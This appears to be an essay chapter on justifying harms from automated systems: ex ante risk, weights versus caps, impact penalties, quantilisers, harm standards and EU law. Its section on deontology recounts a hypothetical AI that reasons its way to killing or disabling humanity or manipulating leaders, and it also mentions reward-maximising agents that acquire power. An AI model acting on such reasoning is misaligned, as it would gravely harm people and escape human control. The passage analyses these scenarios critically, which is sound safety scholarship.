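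If a patient's matching stage has probability $p$, the patient's risk is $1-p$ without the drug and $p$ with it. The drug lowers everyone's risk only if every stage has a probability below one half. Expected deaths fall from 2 to 1 whatever the odds, so the total doesn't show whether the drug raises anyone's risk.

A small improvement may not be enough. If the AB stage has a probability of 49 per cent, the drug cuts Annabelle's risk only from 51 to 49 per cent. Francis and Karhu suggest that a doctor may not be justified in operating on an unconscious patient when surgery is only slightly safer than the disease.

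A programmer cannot rescue the defence by not looking at the patients' blood types. Without that information, each patient has an equal chance of being the one with type AB, and the average risk falls from 2/3 to 1/3, as before. But the blood types are in the patients' files. If ignoring them were enough, any designer could justify harming a predictable group by choosing not to find out who was in it.

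The ex ante defence is therefore weak for many of the harms in earlier sections. The false rumour can only hurt the restaurant owner, the health-cost algorithm predictably underestimated Black patients' needs, and self-driving cars barely safer than average would have put careful drivers in more danger. In each case the policy may still do more good than harm, but the designer has to justify imposing a loss on people who could expect from the start to lose.

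A programmer can sometimes treat the groups differently. If the patients have separate drugs, the programmer can treat Ali and Bianca but not Annabelle. Their risks are then 10, 10 and 20 per cent, so expected deaths fall to 0.4 and nobody's risk rises. A drug may be available only for everyone or for nobody, but software can usually treat users differently. Before applying one ranking rule to every user, a designer should check whether a different rule for some of them would avoid the harm.

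### What a fair chance can justify

The ex ante defence could also be used to justify policies that most people find abhorrent. For example, healthy people might all improve their chances of survival by accepting robots that randomly select a few of them and distribute their organs to patients who need transplants. Francis and Karhu claim only that being in everyone's ex ante interest counts in a policy's favour, not that it makes the policy permissible.

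The philosopher Johann Frick's *Decomposition Test* is stricter. It allows a policy with several stages only if we can justify what happens at every stage, including what a machine does on our behalf, to each person at that time. To support the test, Frick describes 100 children paralysed from the waist down. An automatic process could pick ten of them by lottery, conduct lethal experiments on them and use the results to cure the other 90. Frick thinks this is wrong even if it is in every child's interest before the lottery. But he would allow a doctor to give all 100 children a pill that kills ten and cures the rest.

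Medical Robot fails Frick's test because, when the robot gives the drug, nobody can justify this to the patient who will die. Francis and Karhu reply that only the human decisions to program and use a machine are the kind of thing that needs justifying, not the machine's behaviour.

Francis and Karhu also change Frick's example so that a button kills ten random children immediately and doctors later study their bodies. Each stage now seems to pass Frick's test, since pressing the button is in every child's interest beforehand and none of the children had objected to the later research. Yet if the original experiment is wrong, this one seems equally wrong. They conclude that the real problem is killing children in order to use their bodies. Double effect distinguishes harm intended as a means, like this, from harm that is a foreseen side effect. The pill would cure the 90 even if the other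 ten survived, whereas both experiments need the ten children's bodies. A fair chance may therefore justify a harmful side effect without justifying the same harm as a means.

Medical Robot also depends on nobody being able to change the program. If we could change it, it might be right to program the robot to give the drug and then right to stop it once we learned who would die, which would make the programming pointless. Francis and Karhu suggest that a fair procedure might give us a reason to let the program continue. If we hold a lottery to share out goods unequally, it seems wrong to cancel it merely because we have seen who lost.

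The ex ante defence may stop applying after launch, because a company can change its feed at any time. When the company launches a new ranking, it may not know which restaurant will suffer from false rumours. Once one restaurant has lost customers for a month, the company knows. If it keeps the ranking, it can't appeal to its earlier ignorance, and the restaurant's bad luck in the first month is no reason to make it bear another month's losses.

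### Rights and compensation

Eggert asks what we owe to people whom autonomous systems harm. We usually think that violating someone's right means breaching a duty, but today's machines have no duties. If nobody who built or used the machine breached a duty either, it is unclear who violated the victim's right.

Eggert finds it unsatisfactory to treat the harm as bad luck, like being struck by lightning, because people have a right not to be harmed, and handing a decision to a machine shouldn't remove that right. Programming a machine to behave as if it had duties doesn't solve the problem either, since it still wouldn't understand why harming someone matters. She argues that we owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing. This is a reason against delegating such decisions, even when a machine would do less harm than a person.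 The strength of the reason depends on the decision, and it has little force for a machine that sorts recycling.

Victims may have a claim to compensation even if nobody is to blame. Eggert points out that punishment requires moral responsibility, but a duty to compensate can rest on other grounds, such as having caused the harm or benefited from an injustice. Victims can also have a claim when the harm was justified overall, so a platform may still owe the restaurant compensation even if it shows that its new feed does more good than harm.

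Compensation can conflict with reducing harm. Eggert asks whether we should prefer a world with more harm, in which victims can hold someone accountable, or a world with less harm and no accountability. She does not settle this, but argues that preventing rights violations matters more than being able to remedy them. She also denies that being able to compensate victims afterwards makes causing harm more permissible.

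A binding promise, made beforehand, to compensate the victim is different because it changes what the victim stands to lose. If the platform guarantees to cover all the restaurant's losses from the new feed, the owner loses no money, and the platform can defend the feed to the owner as well as to the viewers. The guarantee works only for losses that money can replace, so it would not help Annabelle.

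## Weights, constraints and limits on optimisation

A designer who maximises a benefit usually goes past the point where further gains are worth the harm they cause. Designers can build a better trade-off into a system in three ways. A *weight* sets how much each unit of harm counts against the benefit, so the system maximises the benefit minus the weight times the harm. A *constraint* caps the harm, and the system maximises the benefit under that cap. A *limit on optimisation* stops the search before it reaches the highest score, which can reduce harms that nobody has measured.

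### A weight and a cap on the same app

In the notification app from an earlier section, sending $x$ notifications a day brings a benefit of $10x - x^2$ and causes a harm of $2x$ by disturbing other people in the room. If the harm has a weight of 1, the system maximises $10x - x^2 - 2x$, which peaks at $x = 4$. If the harm is instead capped at 8, $x$ cannot exceed 4, and the system again sends 4 because the benefit is still rising at that point. The two designs give different results once circumstances change.

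| What changes | Weight of 1 | Cap of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $x$ = 4, harm 8 | $x$ = 4, harm 8 |
| The benefit doubles | $x$ = 4.5, harm 9 | $x$ = 4, harm 8 |
| Each notification disturbs people twice as much | $x$ = 3, harm 12 | $x$ = 2, harm 8 |
| Each notification disturbs people half as much | $x$ = 4.5, harm 4.5 | $x$ = 5, harm 5 |

When the benefit to the app's users doubles, the weight allows more disturbance of the people around them. If 1 is the right weight, this is better than the result under the cap, because the benefit minus the harm is 40.5 with the weight and 40 with the cap. But the people around the users get none of the extra benefit. Anyone who thinks those people have a claim to a certain amount of peace, however much the users enjoy their notifications, will prefer the cap.

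The weight protects users less well when notifications become more disturbing. The app sends fewer, but the total harm still rises from 8 to 12. When notifications become less disturbing, the cap no longer restricts the app, which sends 5 notifications even though the last adds almost no benefit. A designer can avoid both problems by using a weight and a cap together.

### The price a cap implies

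Setting a cap also sets a price, whether or not anyone intends it. If we raise the cap of 8 slightly, the benefit grows by 1 for each extra unit of harm, so the cap treats harm as if it cost 1 per unit. Mathematicians call this implied price the *Lagrange multiplier*. For a cap of $C$, up to 10, it is

$$\frac{10 - C}{2}.$$

A cap of 2 implies a weight of 4, and a cap of 10 implies a weight of zero. The implied weight also depends on the benefit. If the benefit doubles, a cap of 8 implies a weight of 2 instead of 1.

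Comparing how much benefit each cap gives up per unit of harm prevented can show that caps are inconsistent. Suppose a company runs two such apps and caps harm at 2 for the first and 8 for the second. Raising the first cap by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 leaves the total harm unchanged and adds about 0.3 to the total benefit. But the people around the first app's users would have grounds to object, because they would bear more harm for the sake of a higher total benefit.

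Some philosophers doubt that such different goods can be measured on a common scale. Sahlgren and Laitinen discuss this problem for machine learning in *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, using an example from recruitment. A designer who sets a cap does not have to state a rate of exchange between the goods, but the cap implies one that can be calculated. A defender of the cap can reply that this rate measures how much is given up under the cap but does not explain why the cap exists. Similarly, a ban on selling votes implies a price for votes, but nobody decided on the ban by calculating that price.

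### Why systems end up at the cap

As long as the benefit is still rising at the cap, the system will use its whole allowance of harm, which leaves no room for error. Suppose the app's estimate of the harm is right on average, but its error has a standard deviation of 0.5. At an estimated harm of 8, the true harm exceeds the cap half the time. If the designer caps the estimate at 7, the true harm exceeds 8 only about 2 per cent of the time, and the benefit falls from 24 to 22.75.

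The problem gets worse when a system searches many options, because a disproportionate number of the high-scoring options that just pass the test will be more harmful than estimated. This is Goodhart's law applied to the constraint instead of the objective.

### Trade-offs that no weight can reach

Champion's *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* uses the standard definition, by which an option is *Pareto-optimal* if any improvement in one respect would make it worse in another. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of all such options. In the notification app, the frontier runs from $x = 0$ to $x = 5$. Beyond 5, sending fewer notifications would both increase the benefit and reduce the harm.

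A cap can select any point on the frontier, but a weight sometimes cannot. Suppose a platform has three possible feeds:

| Feed | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 100 | 10 |
| Moderate | 40 | 5 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 |

All three feeds are Pareto-optimal. With a weight of $w$, the moderate feed scores higher than the aggressive one only if $w$ is more than 12, and higher than the empty one only if $w$ is less than 8. No weight meets both conditions, so no weight selects the moderate feed, but a cap of 6 does.

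*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example with a smooth curve, where the aim is to minimise a loss of $\cos x$ while keeping a harm of $\sin x$ below a cap, with $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. If the harm is instead multiplied by a weight and added to the loss, any weight below 1 leads to the greatest possible harm, and any weight above 1 leads to no harm and the greatest possible loss. A cap of 0.5 gives $x = \pi/6$, which no weight can produce.

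Someone who cares only about average totals loses nothing by never choosing the moderate feed, because tossing a coin between the aggressive and the empty feed would give an average benefit of 50 and an average harm of 5, which is better than the moderate feed. But never choosing it matters to someone who thinks that 10 units of harm is unacceptable even half the time, perhaps because anything above 6 would put the restaurant out of business. For that person, harm does not get worse in proportion to its size, so a fixed weight per unit misrepresents what they care about.

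A different formula can also select the moderate feed. *Querywise fair learning to rank through multi objective optimization*, a paper on rankings that should be both relevant and fair, proposes *weighted Chebyshev* methods in place of a weighted sum. These methods measure how far each option falls short of the ideal on each objective, then choose the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The ideal here is a benefit of 100 and a harm of 0. If each unit of harm counts 12 times as much as a unit of lost benefit, the largest weighted shortfall is 120 for the aggressive feed, 60 for the moderate one and 100 for the empty one.

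### Training with a weight and with a constraint

The simplest way to train a neural network under a cap on harm is to adjust the weight on the harm during training. This *Lagrangian* method raises the weight when the harm is above the cap and lowers it when the harm is below. In the notification app, suppose the weight starts at 0 and each step adds a quarter of the excess harm. The weight goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and $x$ falls from 5 to 4.5, 4.25 and 4.125. The weight approaches 1 and $x$ approaches 4, so the method finds the weight implied by the cap.

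Ramirez and colleagues compared this method with fixed weights on a small classification task. The model had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for adjusting the weight, the model hit the target 15 times. At the target, the model was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the closest fixed weight.

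The comparison makes the constraint look slightly better than it is, since Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well find a suitable weight. But trying each weight takes a full training run. In a second example, which required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, finding an acceptable weight took seven runs. Constrained training can do it in one, and in their timings it added at most about 5 per cent to the length of a run. But constrained training can also fail to converge. The basic version of the method never converges on the $\cos x$ example, so they had to damp its adjustments.

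Developers of language models often still use a fixed weight. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes one used to train search agents, which look up information before answering. The reward was the quality of the answer plus 0.25 times the agent's progress in finding relevant material, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect answer therefore always earns a higher reward than a worthless one, even if the worthless one followed a perfect search. But a worse answer can still earn more than a better one when the gap in quality is small. An answer of quality 0.6 after a perfect search earns 0.85, while an answer of quality 0.8 with no search progress earns 0.8.

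Before training with the combined reward, the researchers applied several weights to 3,840 saved attempts, in groups of five, to see how often such reversals would happen. They did not consult the final evaluation scores, so they could not choose a weight because it made their method look good. When all five answers in a group are equally bad, the quality score gives the agent nothing to learn from, but the bonus, unlike a cap, still rewards the better searches.

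The weight of 0.25 is reasonable for something the designers only want to encourage. Ramirez and colleagues object to using weights for requirements that are supposed to be non-negotiable. They imagine a language model that must never give an unsafe answer. If its developer trains it with a weight on safety, the model may give a few unsafe answers in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, although nobody decided that this was acceptable. Lowering a weight looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a cap from zero unsafe answers to five visibly changes the requirement. An auditor can also check whether a model meets a cap, but can't do the same for a weight of 0.3 because it doesn't specify a result the model must achieve.

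### One number or several

A more basic dispute is whether designers should combine all objectives into one number. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. By reward they mean a single number, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a capable agent should receive a *vector*, a list with a separate number for each objective.

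They argue mathematically that a weighted sum misses some trade-offs, as it missed the moderate feed. They add that no single number can represent a *lexicographic* ordering, in which any gain in safety outranks any gain in speed. Both points are correct, but they rule out less than they seem to. A single number need not be a weighted sum. The platform could score each feed by its benefit and subtract 1,000 if the harm exceeds 6, and the moderate feed would win. A single number can also represent a lexicographic ordering of finitely many options, because we can number them from worst to best. It fails to do so only when safety and speed vary continuously.

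Vamplew and colleagues also point to animals, which have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. How much food matters compared with water depends on the animal's state. Their opponents can answer that evolution produced all these drives while selecting only for reproductive success. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal rewards in the same way, but they think it is more practical to build them in.

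The two papers partly address different questions, because a single reward could be enough to produce intelligence and still be a bad way to produce a safe system. *Reward is enough* gives an example of an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects, and so learns to use vehicles, persuade people to help and found a company. Vamplew and colleagues note that this resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent system enslaves humanity to make paperclips.

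Their practical case for separate numbers for each objective is stronger than the mathematical one. If a system has learned about safety and speed separately, its owners can change the balance between them without retraining it. After an accident, investigators can see which trade-off the system made. The system can also recognise a trade-off it has never faced and ask for help. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products. If the control system can't reach a responsible person, it could shut down safely, unless the parrot flies straight into the production line.

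But a vector of objectives protects only the interests it includes. If a system has ten separate objectives and none of them covers the restaurant's trade, it will harm the restaurant as readily as a system with one objective would.

### Penalties for changing the world

An *impact penalty* is meant to protect things nobody has listed, by discouraging a system from changing more than its task requires. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) judge the early results promising for some types of side effect but say that important challenges remain.

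One such penalty, *relative reachability*, measures what an action makes impossible or harder to achieve. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines how reachable a state $s$ is from a state $\tilde s$ as

$$R(\tilde s; s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(\tilde s;\,s)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi$ is the number of steps the journey takes under the policy $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the best route takes ten steps, the reachability is about 0.35. If there is no route, it is zero. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, over all states, compared with a baseline. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase can never again reach any state in which the vase is whole, so its penalty is large. Moving a chair costs it very little, because it can move the chair back.

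*Attainable utility preservation* penalises a system for changing its own ability to achieve goals. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, perhaps at random, and estimates how well the system could achieve each one after taking an action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the average size of the difference between the two estimates. Gains count as well as losses, so a robot that took control of a building's locks would be penalised for becoming better able to achieve almost any goal.

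Like the measures of harm in an earlier section, both depend on the baseline, and each of the usual baselines can fail.

| Baseline | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The system resists changes that other people make | A kitchen robot stops you from eating the last apple |
| The world if the system had never acted | If every difference counts, the system may cancel its own good work | A medical robot cures a patient and then kills him, because he would have died without it |
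| The world if the system does nothing at this step | The system ignores the delayed effects of its earlier steps | A robot turns on a tap and has no reason to turn it off before the floor floods |

A designer can fix the last failure by predicting the flood when the robot first reaches for the tap, if the prediction is accurate. Comparing an action with doing nothing also works only if doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for a car on a motorway.

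Neither penalty would do much to protect the restaurant, because both measure changes in what can still happen, and much of what people mind about harm has already happened to them. After a false rumour drives away the restaurant's customers, the ranking service is as able to pursue its auxiliary goals as before. If the customers come back after a year, the harm is also reversible, so relative reachability penalises it only lightly, though the owner has lost a year's income.

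### Searching less hard

If a designer cannot measure a harm even indirectly, the remaining option is to optimise less, which is hard to do usefully. A system that *satisfices* accepts any option that scores above a set level. Vamplew and colleagues report that some safety researchers prefer this to unlimited maximisation, but it can still cause avoidable harm. If a benefit of 24 is good enough for the notification app, both 4 and 6 notifications qualify, so the app may send 6 and cause a harm of 12 instead of 8.

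A *quantiliser* is a safer way to choose among good options. It starts from a *base policy*, a way of acting that the designer trusts, such as imitating people. It ranks the base policy's possible actions by the objective, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as under the base policy. If $q$ is 10 per cent, it chooses from the best tenth of what the base policy might have done.

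No action can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. Write $P(a)$ for the base policy's probability of action $a$, $Q(a)$ for the quantiliser's, and $c(a)$ for any cost that is never negative. Since $Q(a) \le P(a)/q$,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base policy. This bound holds even if the designer does not know what the cost is and the objective rewards it.

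The faulty logs from an earlier section show how this helps. There, one post in a thousand had an enormous error in its favour, so the best of 10,000 was no better than a random pick. A quantiliser whose base policy picks posts at random would get these results:

| Fraction kept, $q$ | Share of picks with a faulty record | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.4 |
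| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

As with "Goldilocks' law", the best level of optimisation lies between too little and too much, but the guarantee does not help the designer find it.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the base policy is. If the old feed showed a false rumour in 2 per cent of visits, a quantiliser with $q$ at 10 per cent could show one in 20 per cent of visits. The guarantee is weaker when harm requires several steps. If the system quantilises each step separately, each can become ten times as likely, so a harmful sequence of five steps can become 100,000 times as likely. Choosing whole plans at once avoids this, but then the system can improve only modestly on the base policy.

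Developers of chatbots more often subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy, usually β times the KL divergence that appeared in the reward-model experiments. The best policy under this penalty gives each action a probability proportional to

$$P(a)\,e^{M(a)/\beta},$$

where $M(a)$ is its measured score. This works well when the scores contain no huge errors, but it doesn't limit how much more likely a single action can become. Suppose the base policy takes some disastrous action once in a million times, and a flaw in the measure gives that action a score 20 points higher than any other. With β at 1, the system takes it 99.8 per cent of the time. A quantiliser with $q$ at 1 per cent would take it at most once in 10,000 times.

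A simple fix is to limit the scores. If every score lies between 0 and 5 and β is 1, no action can become more than $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely. A quantiliser with $q$ at about 0.7 per cent gives the same guarantee.

### Systems that follow rules can be unsafe too

D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that a system that follows deontological rules need not be safe. *Deontology* is the family of ethical theories in which duties and prohibitions do not rest mainly on how good the consequences are. It looks like a natural source of constraints for someone who distrusts calculation and wants to give a system firm moral rules.

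One problem is that almost any action has some chance of seriously harming someone, so a system that may never risk serious harm can't do anything. If the rule instead permits actions whose probability of being safe is above some threshold, the threshold is arbitrary. The rule also gives no guidance when every option falls below the threshold, so a system forced to choose between a thousand deaths and human extinction would have no reason to prefer the thousand deaths. Small permitted risks also add up, as they did for the manufacturer of 100,000 self-driving cars.

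The rules can also lead somewhere terrible. Many deontologists think that reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons to benefit. D’Alessandro sets out an argument from this view, which builds on the work of the philosopher David Benatar:

1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
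3. Harming is wrong unless the benefits are dramatically greater.
4. The expected benefits of a life to the person who lives it are not dramatically greater than the harms.

Therefore having children is wrong. A powerful system that accepted this conclusion might expect people to use it to create vast numbers of new lives, for instance by settling other planets. If its objective were to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, it might kill or disable everyone before that happened.

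That last step turns "do not kill", a constraint on each action, into "minimise the wrongs I will ever commit", an objective with all the dangers of any other objective. A system that treated the prohibition as a limit on what it does now could not kill anyone to prevent later wrongs. D'Alessandro thinks that even this system might persuade a few powerful leaders that humanity should die out. This is more difficult to rule out, because it is hard to say where honest persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

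D'Alessandro's argument shows what could happen, but not how likely it is. It supposes that a system follows a theory to a conclusion that most people would take as proof that the theory is wrong. He replies that we cannot count on a machine to have the common sense to see this. He considers making harm count only twice as much as benefit, equivalent to setting the harm penalty λ to 1, but objects that this starts to look like consequentialism. That resemblance is a problem for a deontologist, but it may not matter to a designer who only wants a safe system.

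### Choosing a point on the frontier

If neither weights nor rules are safe in every case, a designer needs reasons for choosing a method. Champion compares two ways to search for good trade-offs. A *biased* search, in her purely technical sense, uses weights or constraints to aim for one point on the Pareto frontier. An *unbiased* search maps the frontier first, and the designer then chooses a point on it. She argues that both reliably find Pareto-optimal solutions, so wanting such a solution is not a reason to prefer either method.

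Her evidence includes a 2022 study by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente, who used census data to predict salaries while limiting disparities by gender or race. The unbiased method did better on parts of the frontier for gender, and the constraint-based method on parts of the frontier for race. The case is weaker for non-convex problems, such as the one with three feeds. There, Liu and Vicente couldn't get frontiers from the biased method that were good enough to make the comparison.

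Other values therefore have to justify the choice. A biased search is efficient if the designer already knows what trade-off is acceptable. An unbiased search gives finer control and adapts more easily to new data. It can also reveal a *knee*, a point beyond which a small further gain in one respect requires a large loss in another. Champion suggests that designers may owe it to the people affected to avoid unnecessary losses. On this view, an option off the frontier is hard to defend, because someone bears a loss that benefits nobody.

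The frontier for the notification app can show that raising the harm from 8 to 9 adds 0.75 units of benefit, but somebody still has to judge whether that is worth disturbing the people in the room and choose the weight or the cap. Somebody also has to choose which harms to measure. If the designers of the ranking service never list the restaurant's trade, it has no weight or cap and does not appear on the frontier. Only an impact penalty or a limit on the search could then protect it, and neither does so reliably.

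## Standards for accepting a harm

Choosing a weight or a cap means deciding how much harm to accept. Professional bodies, safety engineers, judges and legislators make similar decisions, and their standards differ most in whether a large enough benefit can justify almost any harm or only harm up to a set limit.

### A professional duty to justify harm

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international association of computing professionals and researchers, adopted its current code of ethics in June 2018. Under Principle 1.2, members should avoid harm (ACM, 2018). They must undo or reduce any unintentional harm they cause as far as possible. If harm is an intentional part of a system, they must "ensure that the harm is ethically justified". They must minimise harm in both cases.

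Taken literally, a duty to minimise harm would end most projects, because the surest way to avoid harm from a system is not to build it. Where harm is predictable or unavoidable, the code advises that "the best option may be to not implement the system", but it gives no test for when this is so or for what makes a harm justified.

*An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics* (Becker, 2018) traces the problem to a late change. The clause on intentional harm first appeared in the third draft, with a note explaining that the code did not prohibit work in the defence industry. That draft required members to minimise only unintended harm, so, as Becker pointed out, a team choosing between a bomb that disables electronics and a hydrogen bomb would have had no duty under the principle to choose the less deadly one. The final version extended the duty to all harm.

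Becker's other objections still apply. Like the doctrine of double effect, Principle 1.2 separates intended from unintended harm, but it omits the doctrine's requirement that the good be in proportion to the harm. It also lets the people responsible for a harm justify it themselves, whereas researchers need an ethics board's approval to run risky experiments on human subjects. Becker adds that the code's examples of harm are all "unjustified" injuries or losses, so a company could argue that an injury it considers justified is not a harm.

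ACM describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions and not an algorithm for making them, and it illustrates the reasoning it expects of members with worked cases. In one, a web host called Rogue Services shelters criminals who spread malicious software and refuses every request to stop. Security companies and government organisations write a worm, a self-spreading program, to destroy the criminal services on Rogue's network. ACM finds the intended harm consistent with the code, provided that the worm's creators confine it to its target, protect Rogue's innocent customers and attack only after other approaches have failed.

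The last condition tests for alternatives, which Principle 1.2 does not spell out. That test would have mattered in a similar real incident in 2008, when the company that connected the web host McColo to the internet cut it off. This disrupted several of the world's largest networks of hijacked computers without anyone releasing a worm.

### Five tests

Other fields have more exact standards. In a *cost–benefit* test, we put benefits and harms on a common scale and choose the option with the highest net benefit. The American judge Learned Hand gave a version for negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. A person is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden $B$ is less than the probability $P$ of the accident times the loss $L$:

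$$B < P \times L.$$

Safety engineers in Britain must reduce risks until they are *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. Since a 1949 case about the death of a coal miner, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Engineers usually add an upper limit, above which a risk is intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances, and a lower limit, below which they need to do little more.

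Courts use *necessity and proportionality* to decide whether an interference with someone's rights is lawful. They typically consider whether the interference has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, and whether a less intrusive measure would achieve it equally well. If the interference passes these tests, they consider whether it harms the person too much for what it achieves. The tests mainly bind governments, but they also influence the laws governments make for companies.

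Under American employment law, an employer can be liable for refusing a *less harmful alternative*. Suppose a hiring test rejects a much larger share of Black applicants than of white ones. The employer must show that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the applicants can still win if they identify another method that would meet the employer's needs with a smaller disparity and the employer refuses to adopt it. The health-cost algorithm from an earlier section had such an alternative, which predicted a mixture of cost and health.

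A *fixed limit* forbids a harm, or more than a certain amount of it, whatever the benefit. The European Union's AI Act contains several such limits. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, describes two new ones that apply from 2 December 2026. They ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

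### One choice under all five

Suppose a company can run its feed in two ways. Each year, Design A gives 10 million users one small unit of benefit each and seriously harms 1,000 of them. Design B gives 98 per cent of the benefit and seriously harms 200. Choosing B therefore gives up 200,000 units of benefit a year to prevent 800 serious harms, or 250 units for each harm.

Under a cost–benefit test, B is better than A if a serious harm is worse than the loss of 250 units. Hand's formula gives the same answer for each user. The burden of B is 0.02 units, and it reduces the probability of serious harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, a difference of 0.00008. The company is careless to choose A if

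$$0.02 < 0.00008 \times L, \quad\text{or}\quad L > 250.$$

(Using the whole risk of 1 in 10,000 would give 200 instead of 250. That would be a mistake, because B does not remove the whole risk.)

If one unit is an enjoyable hour worth $1, the dividing line is $250. Almost anyone would put the cost of an eating disorder or a serious injury far higher, so B is clearly the better design. But B's total benefit is 9.8 million units, so if each of its 200 serious harms costs more than $49,000, the company should run neither design. Hand's formula would not reveal this, because it tests whether to take a precaution, not whether to carry on the activity.

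A company that compared A only with having no feed would approve A at any cost per harm up to $10,000. But when the cost per harm is between $250 and $10,000, A is the wrong choice even though it does more good than harm.

| Test | Result | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cost–benefit | B if a serious harm outweighs 250 units | The price of a harm |
| ALARP | B, even at a somewhat lower price | How large a disproportion is "gross" |
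| Necessity and proportionality | B, almost certainly | Whether 98 per cent of the benefit is enough, and how serious the harm is |
| Less harmful alternative | B, if the harm falls mainly on a protected group | Whether 98 per cent meets the company's needs |
| Fixed limit | B if the limit is at least 200 harms and below 1,000 | Where the limit is |

If a cost is grossly disproportionate under ALARP only when it is more than three times the value of the harm averted, the company must choose B whenever a serious harm is worth at least 84 units. It must then look for a Design C that would reduce the remaining 200 harms at a reasonable cost.

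Because B loses 2 per cent of the benefit, it does not achieve the aim equally well, and a strict court could therefore find A necessary. A would then fail at the last step, since 800 serious harms outweigh a fiftieth of an hour's enjoyment per user. In discrimination law, the dispute would be over whether 98 per cent of the benefit is enough to meet the company's needs. If the harm falls evenly on all groups, the company wins without having to explain why it rejected B.

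The tests give the same result in this case because B gives up so little benefit. Suppose B still harmed 200 people but gave only half of A's benefit. Choosing B would then give up 6,250 units of benefit per harm averted. If a serious harm counts as 5,000 units, the cost–benefit test favours A, with a net benefit of 5 million units against 4 million. ALARP with a factor of three still requires B, and so does a limit of 500 harms. The discrimination test no longer requires B, because a design that loses half the benefit hardly meets the company's needs.

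The tests differ on whether enough small benefits can justify a serious harm, and on how large the total benefit must be. Under a cost–benefit test, the benefits must add up to at least as much as the harm. Under ALARP, they must exceed it by a margin. Under a fixed limit, no amount of benefit can justify a harm that reaches a certain level. Someone who shares Scanlon's view that we should compare complaints one at a time would choose B in both versions, because losing half an hour's enjoyment is a much weaker complaint than a serious injury, however many people lose it.

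### "Judged to be acceptable"

The AI Act also requires providers of *high-risk* systems, which include those that screen job applicants, to manage risks that it does not ban. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires a process for doing this throughout a system's life. Providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, eliminate or reduce them "in as far as technically feasible" through design, and add controls for any they can't eliminate. They must also test the system against measures and thresholds defined beforehand. The remaining risk, for each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

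The article does not specify who judges whether a harm is acceptable, or by what standard, so the provider judges first. Read literally, the duty to reduce risk is stricter than ALARP. Both versions of Design B are technically feasible, so the provider would have to choose B even if it lost half the benefit. Other paragraphs soften this duty by limiting it to risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or information, and the provider should aim for an appropriate balance between its measures.

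Legal scholars have tried to supply the missing standard. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the European Commission's original version unworkable and supported amendments that would add reasonableness and cost–benefit considerations, guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people affected. The adopted article has no explicit cost–benefit test. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting acceptable risk through precaution, proportionality and ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). Under that interpretation, a provider would have to choose the cheap version of B but could dispute whether it had to choose the expensive one.

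Providers have time to work this out. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by existing safety laws.

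### Europe's case against engagement-based feeds

An ordinary video feed is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, but the largest platforms must comply with the Digital Services Act. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains the two main duties. Article 34 requires platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society, including how the design of their recommender systems affects those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

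In rights law, proportionality limits what a government may do to a person, but under Article 35 it also limits what a regulator may demand of a platform. In the original case, a platform could hardly argue that B is disproportionate, but it could try to argue this if B halved the benefit.

In its own assessment, published in 2025, TikTok acknowledged that repeated exposure to similar videos can harm people's well-being even when no single video breaks its rules. It put this risk in a broad category with overuse and social comparison, and gave them a single set of ratings. It rated the severity as medium-high and harm as likely, but the risk remaining after its safeguards as "Medium".

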